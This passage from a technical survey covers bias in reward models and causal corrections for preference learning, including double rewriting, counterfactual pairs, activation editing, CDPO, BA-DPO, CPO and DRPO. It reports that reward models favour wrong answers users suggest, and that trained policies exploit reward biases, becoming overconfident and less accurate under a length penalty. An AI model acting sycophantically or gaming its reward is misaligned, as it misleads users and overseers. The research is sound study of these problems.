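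Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for longer answers, and some reward models now prefer shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct one. The older model favoured the wordier version, while several of the newer ones penalised it and sometimes preferred the concise incorrect answer.

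Other biases remain. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user, on questions where each model otherwise scored the right answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. (Product feedback can also encourage such sycophancy, as a later section discusses.)

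### Measuring the effect of one feature

The obvious way to measure a feature's effect is to average the scores of responses that have it and subtract the average for those that don't. But the two groups may also differ in other ways. The causal effect is instead the average of

r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)),

where y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the feature, identical in every other respect. A language model can write the missing version, but it tends to change other things as well.

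Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. To test the method, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't affect the reward. One review went through these steps:

1. The original began with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6.
2. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant. It also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6.
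3. GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6.

The typos caused the 2-point difference between the original and the first rewrite, so comparing those two would wrongly suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates became more negative.

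The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the feature, and that they change the reward by the same amount either way. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since a model may add errors when it lengthens an answer and drop useful details when it shortens one.

For several leading reward models of the time, the simple averages gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of using simple averages. In their mathematics test, Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed but rewrote each answer only once, so some of the penalty for wordiness may come from other changes the rewriter made. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate measurement of a reward model doesn't show how a policy trained on it will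 behave.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Rewritten answers can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, in which a language model lists the qualities that should determine the reward, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version as the winner.

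Crome also needs pairs that teach the reward model what to ignore. It takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither is now any use, so the pair counts as a tie, however much the answers differ in length or style. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ is zero. The usual reward-modelling loss applies to the other pairs.

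Under the supporting theorem, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features, so nobody has to list them. The theorem assumes that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant quality never changes an irrelevant one. Real text violates the second assumption, because making an explanation clearer may also make it longer. The tied pairs are meant to compensate, but this works only if the reward model applies what it learns from useless answers to useful ones.

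Crome's best result was 87.8% accuracy on the RewardBench test, using a Gemma 2 9B model that compares two answers directly. The same model scored 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Most of the improvement over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. Across six combinations of model and training method, Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five and on difficult chat in three.

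### Isolating the relevant features

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate relevant from irrelevant features before fitting the reward. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, and that some of these variables depend on a measured stand-in for the bias, such as length. If the stand-in affects those variables strongly enough, the remaining ones are identifiable up to a reversible transformation. A reward model fitted to the remaining variables then can't use the bias.

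The guarantee depends on what counts as irrelevant. The method keeps only variables that are statistically independent of the stand-in. If the stand-in is length and thorough answers tend to be longer, the method would discard thoroughness too, because it isn't independent of length.

A second theorem needs no stand-in but uses several raters whose rewards are weighted sums of different sets of features. Suppose one rater cares about accuracy, clarity and lists, and another about accuracy, clarity and length. If the raters and texts vary enough, the features the raters share, here accuracy and clarity, are identifiable. But if every rater likes long answers, length is also shared, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it then can't be distinguished from a real quality. Their experiments, on synthetic data and text, test only the version with a stand-in.

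### Editing a reward model after training

Developers can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues average its internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. For a new response with activations h, they compute

h − α (p · h) p

before the final layer turns the activations into a score. With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along p. The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the bias and little else.

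This worked fairly well for length. In the older model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8% after correction.

Removing a preference for confident wording had mixed results. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the correct answer. Removing the preference completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where confidence had carried useful information. No such edit could reduce agreement with mistaken users without a drawback, such as less agreement with users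 who were right.

Other methods edit smaller parts of the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The method then suppresses the features that respond most strongly to harmless changes, such as paraphrases that reverse the model's preference.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. They set these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. The neurons then can't cause two responses to score differently, but any useful information they carry is also lost.

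The table compares this with two corrections that adjust only the final score for length. It shows the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy set, and the worse answer does in the hard set.

| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
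| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression overcorrected and reversed the bias. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids this trade-off, but it made almost no difference for this model. It had slightly more effect when the researchers used the corrected model to label data for DPO. The trained policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 49.7% to 51.2%, or from 37.8% to 39.5% after adjusting for length. The fixed penalty raised the length-adjusted rate to 44.0% but lowered the unadjusted rate to 46.9%.

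### Adjusting DPO for a measured confounder

DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so corrections have to go into its loss. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes CDPO for cases where the data record every confounder. Its examples of confounders are whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, and which Reddit community voted on an answer.

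To estimate the weighted average from the doctors and patients example, CDPO's algorithm inserts different values of the confounder into each prompt and averages the DPO loss over those values.

But it keeps the recorded choice the same for every value. In the medical example, each choice by a doctor would appear once labelled "doctor" and once labelled "patient". Both labels would then show the same 65% preference for technical answers to specialist questions, and a flexible policy would learn 65% for each. DPO learns the same figure without any adjustment, but the correct figure is 26%. Getting 26% would require fitting each choice with its own rater's profession and then averaging the predictions.

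CDPO did predict held-out choices better than DPO, by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points across three small models and two datasets. Its win rates were 0.3 to 2.2 points higher in five of the six cases. In the sixth, which used the largest model and the helpfulness and harmlessness data, CDPO won 57.5% of comparisons and DPO won 58.2%. Since the loss doesn't separate the groups, these gains may have another cause, such as training on several versions of each prompt.

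### Adjusting DPO for raters' biases

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, assume instead that each rater has a fixed bias towards a feature that the developer names. Let u be the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, and let δ be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without. The loss for a choice by rater k is

−log σ(u + θ_k (δ_w − δ_l)),

where θ_k is the rater's bias, learned along with the policy. If θ_k is 1 and the policy hasn't yet moved from the reference, a win for a response with the feature has a training weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 in DPO. A win against the bias has a weight of 0.73. When both responses have the feature, or neither does, the update is the same as DPO's.

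The choices can't determine all of these biases. Suppose two raters compare a long answer with a short one that is otherwise equally good, and they favour the long one with log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5. The extra length might add nothing to quality, in which case the raters' biases towards length are 1.5 and 0.5, or it might add 1, in which case their biases are 0.5 and −0.5. Both explanations predict the same choices.

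Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If enough raters have judged the same pairs, the data determine the differences between their biases, but adding a constant to the feature's value and subtracting it from every bias leaves the fit to the data unchanged. When β is 0.1, moving one unit from bias to quality multiplies the trained policy's odds of writing the long answer rather than the short one by e^10, or about 22,000.

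The developer therefore has to choose the constant. They can keep the feature as common as it is in the reference policy, which assumes that this frequency is right, or set a target, such as using two kinds of name equally often. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice a normative decision that can't be made from the labels.

The researchers first tested BA-DPO on simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain names. In the smaller of two models, DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO kept it at about 0.55. In this test, the researchers knew that the names were irrelevant because they had planted the bias.

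With 227 real raters, DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, removed 77% of it but made the policy's implicit reward favour shorter answers too much. With the penalty at its published strength, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens and led to more frequent formatting than DPO.

### How much of the preference for length is real?

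Longer answers can contain more information, and Ferrara and colleagues accept that such answers are sometimes better, so it is hard to know how much of the preference for length to remove. In the South African example, penalising the winning answer's length would also penalise its advice to check recent sources.

The effect of balancing preference data for length can vary between datasets. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer response was no more likely to win than the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack Exchange questions it fell from 70% to 62%, but the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the initial model and still beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons.

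Correcting one feature can also make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked. One likely reason confidence rose is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

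Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can rule out damage from training a model on a corrected reward, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. The best policy also depends on the reference policy, so the same corrected reward can improve one model and damage another while the reward's test scores stay identical.

They found a related problem when they re-examined the regression method. The method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to different prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. The pooled figure was misleading because only differences within a prompt affect the trained policy.

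A developer can detect such failures by training a model or selecting responses with the original reward, doing the same with the corrected reward, and comparing the two sets of responses on true quality and other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough of this comparison to show that a correction had succeeded, and five showed true reward falling in at least one setting. Even a full comparison covers only the features the developer chose to measure.

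## How do causal estimators learn from rated texts and from pairs?

Causal estimators use records of how people responded to some texts to estimate how they would respond to a new policy's texts. Causal preference optimisation (CPO), the method of Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, uses outcome data, while doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) uses comparisons.

### What the estimate is for

CPO's target is the average outcome if randomly chosen people read the policy's texts. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes text y, and g(y) the average outcome if everyone in the population read it. The target is

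V(π) = Σ π(y) g(y),

where the sum is over all texts. As in the restaurant example, this can differ greatly from the average among people who chose to read those texts.

Lin and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate V(π) from records:

- **Random assignment:** which text a person reads is unrelated to how they would respond to any text. Paid raters usually meet this condition, because the platform hands out texts at random.
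- **No interference:** a person's response doesn't depend on which texts other people read. This could fail if raters discussed the texts with each other.
- **Coverage:** the experiment had some chance of showing any text that the policy might write.

### Reweighting the rated texts

Let μ(y) be the probability that the experiment shows text y. Multiplying and dividing each term of the target by μ(y) gives

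V(π) = Σ μ(y) [π(y) / μ(y)] g(y).

This is an average over the experiment's texts, in which each text has the importance weight ω(y) = π(y) / μ(y). Coverage ensures that we never divide by zero. Random assignment and no interference ensure that the people who happened to read y respond, on average, as everyone would, so recorded outcomes can stand in for g(y). With n records of a text y_i and an outcome o_i, the estimate is

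V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ ω(y_i) o_i.

For example, suppose an experiment shows texts A and B equally often, and their average outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2. The new policy writes A nine times in ten. The weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for B, so the estimate is

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74.

This equals 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, the average the policy would achieve. The unweighted average of the records is 0.5.

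CPO trains the policy to raise this estimate. Training puts upward pressure on each rated text's probability, in proportion to the text's outcome times its weight. The pressure on B is upward too, since 0.2 is positive, but the pressure on A is stronger and the probabilities must sum to 1. With real text, probability can also move to the rated texts from countless unrated ones. When data is limited, a policy can therefore raise the estimate simply by making all the rated texts more likely, including the bad ones.

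Coverage is also hard to satisfy when raters judge a fixed list of comments. A policy violates it by writing any new sentence, because that sentence had no chance of appearing in the experiment. Lin and colleagues consider coverage unlikely to be a problem in practice, partly because developers often fine-tune the model on the same kind of text first. In their experiments, they also replace the known μ with an estimate from a language model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts. This gives new sentences a positive probability, but it adds the assumption that the texts were drawn from that model.

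### Adding an outcome model

Another way to estimate V(π) is to train a model ĝ to predict the outcome from the text, then average its predictions over the policy's texts. This works only if the predictions are right. Suppose ĝ has swapped the two values and predicts 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The estimate of V(π) is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Doubly robust CPO (DR-CPO) starts from the outcome model's estimate and adds a correction based on its errors in the experiment:

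V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ ω(y_i) [o_i − ĝ(y_i)] + average of ĝ over the policy's texts.

The swapped model is 0.6 too low for A and 0.6 too high for B. The correction is therefore 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, and adding it to 0.26 restores 0.74.

The method also works when the weights are wrong, as long as the outcome model is right. The model's errors then average zero for each text, so the correction also averages zero, whatever the weights are. The table shows what happens when a developer wrongly believes that the experiment showed A 75% of the time.

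| Outcome model | Assignment probabilities | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Swapped | Right | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Swapped | Wrong | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that when both components are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is wrong too, and here it is slightly worse than the estimate from weighting alone. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) studies the same kind of estimator for averages from incomplete data, and warns that results can be highly sensitive to modelling assumptions when much of the information is missing. With text, nearly all of the information is missing, because each person reads very few of the possible texts.

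In a real experiment the developer knows the assignment probabilities, so the outcome model can be wrong without biasing the estimate. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest training it on large amounts of confounded data, such as ratings from people who chose what to read, and using a smaller randomised dataset for the correction. Without randomised data, the outcome model must be right, which generally requires recording and adjusting for every confounder.

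### When the outcome model reduces noise

If weighting alone is already right on average, the reason to add an outcome model is to reduce variance, which is how much the estimate would change from one sample to another. Lin and colleagues prove that DR-CPO has lower variance than weighting alone if the weighted prediction errors, ω(g − ĝ), vary sufficiently less than the weighted outcomes, ωg. The result also requires many more generated texts than rated ones, so that averaging the predictions adds little noise. Generated texts are easy to collect because nobody has to rate them.

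In the example, suppose everyone rates A exactly 0.8 and B exactly 0.2. Each record adds either 1.44 or 0.04 to CPO's average, so the variance per record is 0.49. With a perfect outcome model, the correction has no variance. Even the swapped model lowers the variance to 0.36, because its predictions are at least in the right range. But a model that predicts −0.8 and −0.2 raises it to 1.96, four times the variance with no model.

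An outcome model can't reduce the variance that comes from different people responding differently to the same text. This variance depends on the squared weights and is the same for CPO and DR-CPO.

### Why long texts have unstable weights

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the text's importance weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the new policy makes each token 5% more likely than the source did, a 100-token text has a weight of about 130 and a 200-token text has a weight of about 17,000. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO* that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with length.

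Suppose the per-token ratios are independent and each typically differs from 1 by about 0.1. The average squared weight is then 1.01 to the power of the number of tokens. Dividing the number of records by this average gives a rule-of-thumb estimate of how many equally weighted records would be as informative. For 10,000 rated texts, the estimate is about 3,700 if each text has 100 tokens and about 70 if each has 500.

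Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it reuses responses from an older version of the policy. One remedy is clipping, which caps extreme weights and so lowers variance but introduces bias (*EPIC*, 2026). Developers also commonly weight each token by its own ratio alone (*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, 2026), which ignores how likely the preceding text was. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, instead multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token, and proves that this corrects each token's gradient without bias and with less variance than the full product.

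Shen and colleagues keep the weight of the whole text but pass it through a smooth function that shrinks very large values. On mathematics problems, this raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative, but on an 8-billion-parameter model it only tied with one of the alternatives. These results come from tasks with checkable answers and responses written by a recent version of the same model. But CPO may have to reweight human-written comments, which can be much further from what the policy would write.

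Estimating the weights is difficult even when no policy is being trained. *Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) used weights to predict the average response to one collection of texts from ratings of another. It estimated the weights in two ways, by training a classifier to tell the collections apart and by prompting GPT-3 to imitate each collection and comparing the probabilities it gave each text. For hate speech ratings, moving from Reddit to the social network Gab, the error was 0.26 standard deviations with the classifier and 0.94 with GPT-3. For ratings of how positive a sentence is, GPT-3 did better, with an error of 0.38 against the classifier's 0.83. A model that simply predicted the ratings, without weights, had errors of 0.35 for hate speech and 0.90 for positivity, so badly estimated weights can be worse than none.

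### Experiments with hate speech and Hong Kong texts

Lin and colleagues tested CPO and DR-CPO on two datasets. In one, paid raters marked comments from Reddit and Gab as hateful or not, and the aim was to write less hateful text. The other came from the survey experiment about the Hong Kong protests, and the aim was to write text that raised readers' support for US backing of the protesters.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset's texts, then applied each method by training a small set of added weights. The baselines were the fine-tuned model itself and outcome-only training, which maximised the outcome model's predictions without a correction. For hate speech, the outcome model was another Llama 2 7B. Language models predicted the Hong Kong ratings poorly, so the outcome model for that dataset was a linear regression on counts of word categories.

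For each dataset, they made 2,000 prompts by cutting off texts at random points. Each model completed the prompts, and GPT-4 chose the less hateful or more convincing of two completions. The table shows win rates, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes 50%.

| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against the fine-tuned model | 51.7% | 52.8%* |
| CPO against outcome-only training | 53.8%* | 54.2%* |
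| DR-CPO against the fine-tuned model | 52.4%* | 47.7%* |
| DR-CPO against outcome-only training | 56.0%* | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1%* |

The differences are small, which Lin and colleagues partly attribute to training so few model weights. DR-CPO did best on hate speech, where outcomes are fairly easy to predict. CPO clearly beat it on the Hong Kong texts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the poor outcome model added noise to DR-CPO's results on those texts, while weighting alone suited the experiment's carefully randomised texts.

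They also estimated each policy's average outcome with the doubly robust formula. The Hong Kong results show how the correction can change the ranking.

| Training | Outcome model's prediction | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.76 | −0.26 | 24.51 |
| Outcome-only | 25.01 | −2.75 | 22.26 |
| CPO | 24.72 | 1.25 | 25.97 |
| DR-CPO | 24.89 | 0.27 | 25.16 |

The outcome model's prediction is highest for the policy trained only to maximise that prediction, but this policy ranks last once people's ratings are used to correct the predictions. This looks like the overoptimisation described earlier, detected here with a rated dataset. The correction depends on estimated weights, though, and the results have no confidence intervals.

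The estimated outcomes sometimes differ from GPT-4's preferences. On hate speech, DR-CPO and outcome-only training had almost the same estimated outcome (0.245 and 0.244, where higher is better), yet GPT-4 preferred DR-CPO 56% of the time. On Hong Kong, DR-CPO had a higher estimate than the fine-tuned model but won only 47.7% of comparisons with it.

### How far to trust the judge

To check GPT-4's choices, Lin and colleagues asked 30 people to judge 200 of the Hong Kong pairs, with about three people per pair. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.17 among the people and 0.22 between the people and GPT-4. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human judges.

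But if both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.17 means two people agree on only about 58% of pairs, and 0.22 means a person and GPT-4 agree on 61%. So GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other mainly because people agree little more often than chance. Random errors by the judge would push win rates towards 50% and hide real improvements, while a consistent bias towards some style could create false ones. The check didn't cover hate speech.

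The question GPT-4 was asked as judge also differs from the estimand. People in the survey read one text and rated their support for US involvement, while GPT-4 saw two texts and chose the more convincing one. A direct test would randomly assign texts from the new policies to new readers and compare their ratings.

### The test with negated outcomes

To test robustness to confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating, so that 60 became −60, and trained the outcome model on the negated ratings. DR-CPO still used the original ratings for its correction. For each method, they compared the policy from the negated outcome model with the policy from the normal one on 600 prompts.

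With outcome-only training, the version with the normal outcome model won 54.6% of comparisons against the version with the negated one, so negation did harm. CPO doesn't use an outcome model, so its comparison was between two separate training runs, which split almost evenly (50.5%). But with DR-CPO, the version with the negated outcome model won 54.4% of comparisons.

Double robustness can explain why negation did no harm, but not why it helped. By the variance calculation above, a perfectly negated model should make the estimate four times as noisy. Lin and colleagues leave explaining the improvement to future work. One possible reason is that DR-CPO generates its unrated texts with a pre-trained model that has not seen the Hong Kong texts. When all predictions are positive, training pushes the policy towards this generic writing. When they are all negative, it pushes the policy away from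 it and towards the experiment's own texts. With unlimited data the two effects would cancel, but with limited data they may not.

The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this test either. It requires a correct outcome model or correct assignment probabilities, but here the outcome model was wrong and a language model had estimated the probabilities.

Negation is also a strange kind of confounding. Lin and colleagues compare it to hostile fans flooding a celebrity's posts with bad ratings. Ordinary confounding changes who rates which texts, so it distorts some ratings more than others and can reverse the order of two texts while leaving the rest alone, whereas negation reverses every ordering by the same rule. Negation severely tests whether the correction can overcome a bad outcome model, but it doesn't test whether CPO can learn from people who chose what to read. With data from those people,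 the correction itself would use biased ratings.

### Are RLHF and DPO special cases?

Lin and colleagues describe outcome-only training as mathematically equivalent to RLHF. If one removes clipping and the other stabilising terms from PPO, its objective is the average of

[π(y) / π_old(y)] × reward(y)

over texts that an earlier policy π_old wrote. Outcome-only training maximises the same expression, with ĝ as the reward and a fixed model as π_old.

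Outcome-only training matches only part of RLHF. PPO keeps generating new responses from the latest policy, so its probability ratios stay close to 1, whereas outcome-only training reweights texts from one fixed model. RLHF also has a KL penalty, and its reward model learns from comparisons, so the model recovers only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. CPO's wins over outcome-only training therefore aren't evidence that it would beat well-run RLHF.

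CPO is less closely linked to DPO, though both train directly on human judgments and use ratios of probabilities. Lin and colleagues suggest that one might derive DPO's objective from CPO's for paired data, but they don't give a derivation. The two methods also use the ratios differently. CPO's weight on a highly rated text grows as the policy comes to favour that text, up to a maximum of 1/μ(y), while DPO's weight on a pair shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to favour the winner.

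### Double robustness for pairs

Lin and colleagues also left extending DR-CPO to comparisons for future work. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) developed such a method, DRPO, which doesn't depend on any reward or assume Bradley–Terry. It targets the probability that a person prefers the policy's response to one from the source of the data, the same win rate that IPO maximises. Xu and colleagues call the source the reference policy and assume that it generated the two responses in each pair independently.

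DRPO combines two models:

- **A preference model** predicts people's choices, as in Nash learning. It can also be a Bradley–Terry reward model.
- **A model of the source** estimates μ(y | x), the probability that the source writes a given response. This is necessary because the responses may come from another company's model or a mixture of models.

Weighting alone gives a simple formula: the policy's win rate is half the average importance weight of the winning responses. Suppose the source writes A and B equally often, 80% of people prefer A to B, and the policy writes A nine times in ten. The weights are again 1.8 and 0.2. A quarter of pairs contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each. The winners' average weight is

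0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.24,

so the win rate is 0.62.

A preference model that wrongly predicts that only 20% prefer A to B would put the win rate at 0.38. DRPO corrects this by adding the average of

½ [ω(y₁) − ω(y₂)] × (recorded choice − predicted choice),

where the recorded choice is 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 if they chose y₂. Pairs of identical responses add nothing. In each mixed pair, the weights differ by 1.6 and the prediction is wrong by 0.6, which adds 0.48 on average. Half the pairs are mixed, so the total correction is 0.24 and the estimate returns to 0.62.

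During training, DRPO maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. As in RLHF, it generates new responses from the current policy and scores them with the preference model. It computes the correction from the recorded pairs.

### What the guarantee is worth

The bias in DRPO's estimate is at most on the order of the product of the preference model's error and the source model's relative error. If either error is zero, the estimate approaches the true win rate as data accumulate. If both are around 10%, the product is around 1%. When the product shrinks fast enough with more data, no regular estimator is more precise in large samples.

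Xu and colleagues also bound how far each trained policy falls short of the best achievable average reward when Bradley–Terry holds. Let e_r be the reward model's error, e_μ the source model's relative error, v a measure of the policy class's complexity and c a positive constant. Leaving out constant factors and a smaller term, the bounds are:

| Method | Upper bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | β + √(v/n) + e_r |
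| DPO | e^(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + e_μ |
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + e_r e_μ |

If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), then with 10,000 comparisons each would be about 0.1, ignoring constants, and their product would be about 0.01. With a suitable β, DRPO's bound is then smaller than the other two.

A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method performs better, although Xu and colleagues argue that the bounds for PPO and DPO are tight in some settings. The term e_μ in DPO's bound also depends on what the policy class can represent. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a fully flexible policy, DPO finds the best policy for whichever reference the developer puts in its loss, even if a different model produced the data. Using the wrong reference matters when the policy class can express the true reward relative to the model that produced the data but not relative to the reference in the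 loss.

When the Bradley–Terry model fails, a similar bound applies to DRPO's win rate relative to the best policy in the class. This is an advantage over DPO, which can move in the wrong direction when its policy class is too weak.

All the bounds assume that no importance weight exceeds a fixed limit. The tables above treat this limit as a constant, but it multiplies the main error terms in the proof, and for long texts it could be enormous.

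### DRPO against PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues first checked the estimate itself. They fine-tuned models to write film reviews, used a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, and deliberately spoiled one or both of DRPO's component models. The spoiled preference model gave random predictions, and the spoiled source model was the base model before fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their mean squared errors correspond to these typical errors in the estimated win rate:

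| Components | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.7 points | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Preference model wrong | 15.8 points | 13.7 points | 12.9 points |
| Source model wrong | 25.9 points | 14.6 points | 9.2 points |
| Both wrong | 51.5 points | 26.3 points | 21.4 points |

Having one good component clearly helps, but an error of 9 to 13 points is too large to tell most policies apart. With a bad preference model, the error hardly fell after 1,000 pairs, although in theory it should keep falling towards zero. It probably levelled off because Xu and colleagues capped the importance weights at 100, which stops the correction from removing all of the preference model's error.

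The cap is much tighter in training, where weights must lie between 0.04 and 2.5. If the policy writes a response 50 times as often as the source does, the capped correction removes only a twentieth of the preference model's error on that response. The version people would actually use is therefore not fully doubly robust, and it falls furthest short on the responses whose probabilities training has changed most.

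They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the outputs. On summaries, DRPO beat PPO and DPO by a wide margin at every sampling temperature they tried. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%.

On the dialogue data, DRPO with a general preference model did best. With a Bradley–Terry model, it won 57% of comparisons with PPO and roughly tied with DPO. Xu and colleagues also measured how often each method beat the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. According to their conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, DRPO won 84.8% of these comparisons, DPO won 84.1%, and Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, won 90.9%.

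These experiments don't isolate the effect of double robustness. Part of DRPO's lead over DPO may come from generating new responses during training, which DPO doesn't do. The researchers tuned PPO but ran DPO and most of its variants with default settings. DRPO's 98.5% win rate was against IPO, which aims at the same quantity, so it probably reflects those settings more than the merits of the two methods.

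### What the correction can't fix

DRPO uses the recorded choices to correct errors in the preference model, so it can't protect against choices that are misleading. In the earlier example of doctors and patients, 65% of the people who asked specialist questions chose the technical answer, but only 26% of everyone would have. If a developer supplied a preference model that correctly predicted 26%, DRPO's correction would pull the estimate back towards 65%. If convincing mistakes misled the raters, the correction would likewise pull an accurate estimate towards their choices.

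Frauen and colleagues see doubly robust methods as a natural use of causal inference in preference learning. But they point out that some responses are more likely than others to reach raters, and that judgments may be missing for unrecorded reasons. Modelling the source of the responses corrects for how often that source writes each one, but not for which responses reach raters or which judgments are missing.

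DRPO also shares IPO's limitations. Its win rate depends on which responses the source wrote, and it assumes that both responses in a pair were drawn independently from that source.

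## Can feedback from ordinary use replace randomised ratings?

A popular product collects reactions to far more texts than paid raters could judge. But users choose what to ask and whether to react, so neither the prompts nor the reactions are random samples.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user's verdict on one response | The verdicts of everyone who didn't click |
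| Edits | Which parts of the model's text or code the user changed | Whether the user was fixing a mistake or had changed their mind |
| Copied text | That the user wanted the text elsewhere | Whether it was correct, and whether people who didn't copy it were satisfied |
| Continued conversation | That the user sent another message | Whether they were interested or still lacked an answer |

Feedback from ordinary use has three problems: some users are more likely to respond than others, silence can mean several things, and a user may be pleased without having been well served.

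### Who clicks

Suppose 1,000 people read answer A and 600 of them are satisfied. One in 10 satisfied readers clicks thumbs-up, while one in 40 dissatisfied readers clicks thumbs-down. The developer sees 60 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 86%, although only 60% of readers were satisfied.

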